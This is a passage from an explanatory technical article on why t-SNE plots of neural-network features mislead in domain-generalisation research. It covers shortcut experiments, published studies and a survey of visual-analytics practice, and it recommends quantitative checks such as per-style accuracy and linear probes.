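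Of the four sources, only the textbook gives t-SNE settings. Its code runs t-SNE for 500 steps with a perplexity of 15 and a fixed seed.

### Inferences that do not hold

#### Tight training clusters as a sign of robust features

The textbook also has an experiment with a planted shortcut. Its code adds a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top left corner of every automobile image in the training set, but not to the cat images, and trains a second network on the altered set.

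| Training images | Test images without the square | Test images with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Square on every automobile | 63.0% | 98.0% |

With the square present, the second network separates the classes better than the first one ever does. The book has no t-SNE plot of the second network, but that network's clusters on such images would probably look cleaner than those of the first. Without the square, the second network's accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A plot of images with the square would have made the second network look like the better one, although it generalises worse.

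#### Tighter clusters under a new method

DISPEL shows how a method can tighten clusters without improving any predictions. A second network, a ResNet-50, takes each image and selects which of the image's features to set to zero. Suppose the first feature is the dog score and the second is the elephant score, and two sketches have features $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, which are 1.4 apart. If the second network keeps only the feature for the class it predicts, they become $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, which are 4.2 apart. The classifier still labels the first a dog and the second an elephant. If the first sketch is really of an elephant, it is still misclassified, and it now lies deeper in the dog cluster.

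This is an extreme case, because DISPEL's training penalises masks that greatly change the predicted probabilities. But the case means tighter clusters after masking are not independent evidence of better features.

Chang and colleagues also tested DISPEL on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and one result is a possible counterexample. At Location 43 the clusters became more concentrated, as they did elsewhere, but the table shows accuracy falling from 57.9% to 56.3%. They explain that 57.9% is a published figure for ordinary training and that their own network reached only 55.1% before masking, so masking raised its accuracy by about one point. This comparison is fairer because the mask was applied to their own network, and it weakens the counterexample. Still, a reader could not tell from the plots whether accuracy had risen by one point or fallen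 by more than one.

#### Gaps between clusters

The width of a gap on the map depends partly on the perplexity, as in the earlier example with six images. Each panel also comes from a separate run with its own scale, so a wider gap in one panel does not necessarily mean a wider gap between the feature vectors.

Even a real gap between groups may not help the classifier. In the earlier example of two tight clusters, the sketches of dogs and elephants differ only in the second feature, which the final layer ignores. A t-SNE plot of the sketches alone would show the two animals in separate groups, yet the classifier would label 84% of the elephants as dogs.

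The figures in *Frequency Decomposition* and those by Chang and colleagues show each unseen style on its own. Separate class clusters in such a plot suggest that the encoder distinguishes the classes within that style, but they cannot show that the final layer, which was trained on other styles, labels them correctly.

#### Mixed styles in one cluster

If sketched dogs and photographed dogs share a cluster in a t-SNE plot, this can suggest, but does not prove, that the encoder ignores style. Saha, Kanakis and colleagues (2019) drew a similar conclusion in *Domain Agnostic Feature Learning for Image and Video Based Face Anti-spoofing* about a network that distinguishes live faces from printed photographs and replayed videos. They trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, made with different cameras, lighting, printers and screens.

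In their t-SNE plot, live faces and attacks from the fourth dataset lie among the corresponding training images, and they conclude from this that the network generalises well. Its error rate on that dataset, the average of the rates at which it accepted attacks and rejected live faces, was 15.87%. Ordinary training gave 20.12%, so the method helped, but about one decision in six was still wrong, which is a lot for a security check despite the well-aligned plot.

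Making features from different datasets hard to tell apart can also do harm. Saha and colleagues used a component that does this separately for live faces and for attacks, and it lowered the average error on another test dataset from 10.27% to 8.05%. Adding a second component that did the same without regard to class raised the error to 23.4%. Kempf and colleagues similarly found that doodles moved close to other styles without becoming easier to classify.

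A mixed cluster also does not show that the features contain no information about style. Suppose an encoder has 2,048 features that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the means for dog photographs and dog sketches are 4 apart. A linear classifier can then tell the two styles apart with 97.7% accuracy. But the squared distance between two images averages 4,096 within a style and 4,112 between styles, with a standard deviation of about 128. An image's nearest neighbours would come from both styles, and t-SNE would probably draw one mixed cloud, although a final layer could still use the direction that separates the styles.

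#### Loose clusters

An encoder may still capture the difference between classes when its t-SNE plot shows loose or overlapping clusters. Before developing DISPEL, Chang and colleagues tried a simpler method on an ordinarily trained network. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time between images to see how much the predictions depended on it. Then they set the least important features to zero, the same ones for every image, which raised accuracy on the held-out PACS styles.

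Setting a feature to zero for every image has the same effect as giving it zero weight in the final layer. This adds no information to the network, so the original, looser features could already support a better classifier. The reported gain may be overstated, because the published results use the share of removed features that worked best for each held-out style, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The conclusion also fits the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which refitting only the final layer gave much better results with the same encoder.

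A classifier can also be fairly accurate when its t-SNE plot shows loose clusters. Chang and colleagues describe the class boundaries in their plot of sketches as blurred and hard to separate, yet DISPEL classified 85.2% of sketches correctly, compared with 82.5% of cartoons.

#### Tight clusters as proof of a shortcut

Tight clusters are also only weak evidence of shortcut learning. Training tends to pull the images of each class together whichever cue the network uses, as the work on neural collapse found. Suppose that 95% of networks that rely on a shortcut have tight training clusters, and so do 90% of those that don't. Finding tight clusters then multiplies the odds of a shortcut by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$, which would raise a probability of 50% to 51%.

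In some published figures, tight clusters accompany good results on unseen data. In the radar study by Kim and colleagues, the real images formed clear class clusters in the network that classified almost 95% of them correctly. The textbook's original cat and automobile network also produced two visible clumps, and adding the white square lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. The clumps are not evidence that this network used some other shortcut, though it may have.

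### Surveys of how people use t-SNE

Misreadings like these are common in visual analytics, a field that depends on such plots. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that present tools or methods for exploring data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, more than twice as many as any other technique, and UMAP in 31. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of technique. Almost none reported settings such as perplexity or the random seed.

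The reviewers sorted the uses into seven tasks and compared them with earlier tests of each technique. They rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster density, and class separability (how distinctly the coloured classes stand apart). Class separability is the task most like the figures above, because people often judge it to explain how a trained classifier works. Jeon and colleagues note that t-SNE shows quite well how much classes mix but exaggerates the distances between them.

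Their rating for outliers seems too generous for unseen styles. The rating draws on the user study by Xia and colleagues, in which people found outliers more easily with t-SNE and UMAP than with other methods. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme, and Liu and colleagues found photographs of textures inside clusters of deer and trucks. A person may easily spot points that lie outside every cluster on the map but miss outliers that t-SNE has placed inside one.

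"Misuse" in this review means using a technique for a task it does not suit, even if the reviewers found no wrong conclusion. By the same standard, about half the uses of PCA and of multidimensional scaling, another mapping method, were misuse. Classifying the uses involved judgement, and the two coders' initial agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### Reasons for the misuse

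Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners and 8 experts about these techniques. Eight of the practitioners had tuned the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive plot with well-separated classes, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Class separation in a plot is hardly a finding if someone tuned the settings to produce it.

Three practitioners used UMAP because they feared reviewers would object to a less familiar technique. Five followed colleagues' recommendations. One of them recalled, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification."

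All eight experts agreed that misuse persists despite published warnings. Five blamed the well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes alternatives less convenient by comparison. Two suggested that people prefer plots with clearly separated groups. These are opinions from a small group, but they would help explain why misuse continued after widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

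None of this measures practice in computer vision. The 136 papers come from visualisation journals and conferences, and only one of the 12 practitioners worked in computer vision. A 2025 review by Cashman and colleagues, which Jeon and colleagues cite, covers physics, chemistry, biology and business, but not computer vision. The consequences may be milder in computer vision, where a t-SNE plot usually accompanies measured accuracies, than in visual analytics, where the plot is often the main thing the analyst works with.

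### What a plot can do

A t-SNE plot is a quick way to find things worth checking. For example, in the first plot by Saha and colleagues, for a network with ordinary training, print attacks from the unseen dataset lie far from the print attacks in training, while replay attacks lie closer to live faces. This suggests that the network might mistake replayed videos for live people more often than it does prints. Separate error rates for the two kinds of attack would test that.

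Plots can also expose faults in the data. A point of one colour deep inside a cluster of another may be a mislabelled image, a correctly labelled image that the network has misclassified, or one that t-SNE moved across a gap because of a tiny difference in its features. Opening the image often shows which. Several points in almost the same place may be copies of one image, which would matter if some copies were in the training set and others in the test set.

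If one class splits into several clumps, the clumps may differ in something that nobody labelled. Sketches of dogs, for example, might divide into heads and whole bodies, or into pencil and ink. The split may not be real, because t-SNE can create clumps at low perplexity. But a researcher can use the clumps to choose which images to compare, and can easily measure accuracy on each clump.

### Better checks, in order

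The first check is accuracy on each held-out style, broken down by class. Averaging over styles can hide a failure on one style, and averaging over classes can hide that the classifier labels nearly every image as a dog. The comparison should use the same pretrained network, several training runs and a baseline from the researchers' own code. Chang and colleagues needed their own baseline at Location 43 because using the published one reversed the sign of their result. If accuracy is as high on the new style as on the training styles, there is no generalisation failure to explain with the clusters.

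If accuracy is low, the next step is to measure distances between the original feature vectors, not between points on the map. The within-to-between ratio should be calculated for the new style as well as the training styles. It is also useful to know where each class has moved. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean feature vector of class $k$ in the training style and $\nu_k$ its mean in the new style. The ratio

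$$c_k=\frac{\lVert \nu_k-\mu_k\rVert}{\min_{j\neq k}\lVert \nu_k-\mu_j\rVert}$$

is below 1 if the class is still closest to its own training mean and above 1 if another class is closer.

In the two-cluster example, the photographs have means of $(4, 0)$ for dogs and $(-4, 0)$ for elephants, and the sketches have means of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. This gives $c_k = 3.2/5.1 \approx 0.6$ for dogs and $5.1/3.2 \approx 1.6$ for elephants. The elephant value shows that the elephant sketches have moved towards the dog photographs, even though the within-to-between ratio of the photographs is an excellent 0.005. One weakness of $c_k$ is that it counts all features equally, including those that the final layer ignores.

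Class means can mislead when a class is spread out, so the third check uses individual images. It counts how many of the photographs nearest to each sketch in the original feature space have the same label as the sketch. In the example, the nearest photograph has the right label for 84% of dog sketches and 16% of elephant sketches, or 50% on average. The nearest other sketch almost always has the right label. These results suggest that the encoder separates the sketched animals but does not place them near the matching photographs.

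The textbook's neighbour check used the two-dimensional map. Running it on the 16 original features would have avoided any errors the map introduced.

The fourth check is a linear probe, fitted on some labelled sketches and tested on others. In the example it would score close to 100%, which would suggest that the errors come from the final layer. Fitting the same probe to the encoder before it was trained on the task shows how much that training contributed.

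None of these measurements identifies the cue, which takes an intervention such as removing colour or disrupting texture and measuring how the classifier's answers change. The textbook's white-square experiment has the right structure because it tests both networks on both kinds of image. The original network lost only 3 points when the square appeared, so the square made images only slightly harder to recognise. Without that comparison, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the altered images look odd. The radar study instead changed the suspected cue during training, and its noise-only version partly controlled for the extra variety in the images.

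A t-SNE plot should come last, when there are measurements to compare it with. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing the settings with a measure of how faithfully the map preserves the relevant structure, then marking the points it places badly. That measure should not be class separation, which would favour the settings that make the classes look most distinct. For a plot of an unseen style, readers need to know which layer the features come from, the number of images and how they were chosen, the perplexity, and whether PCA was applied first. Panels being compared should use the same images and settings, and running t-SNE with several seeds shows which groups persist.

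A panel for an untrained or only pretrained encoder provides a baseline. Plots should show training and unseen images together, with colour for class and symbol for style. Marking misclassified images would also show whether errors lie between clusters or inside them.
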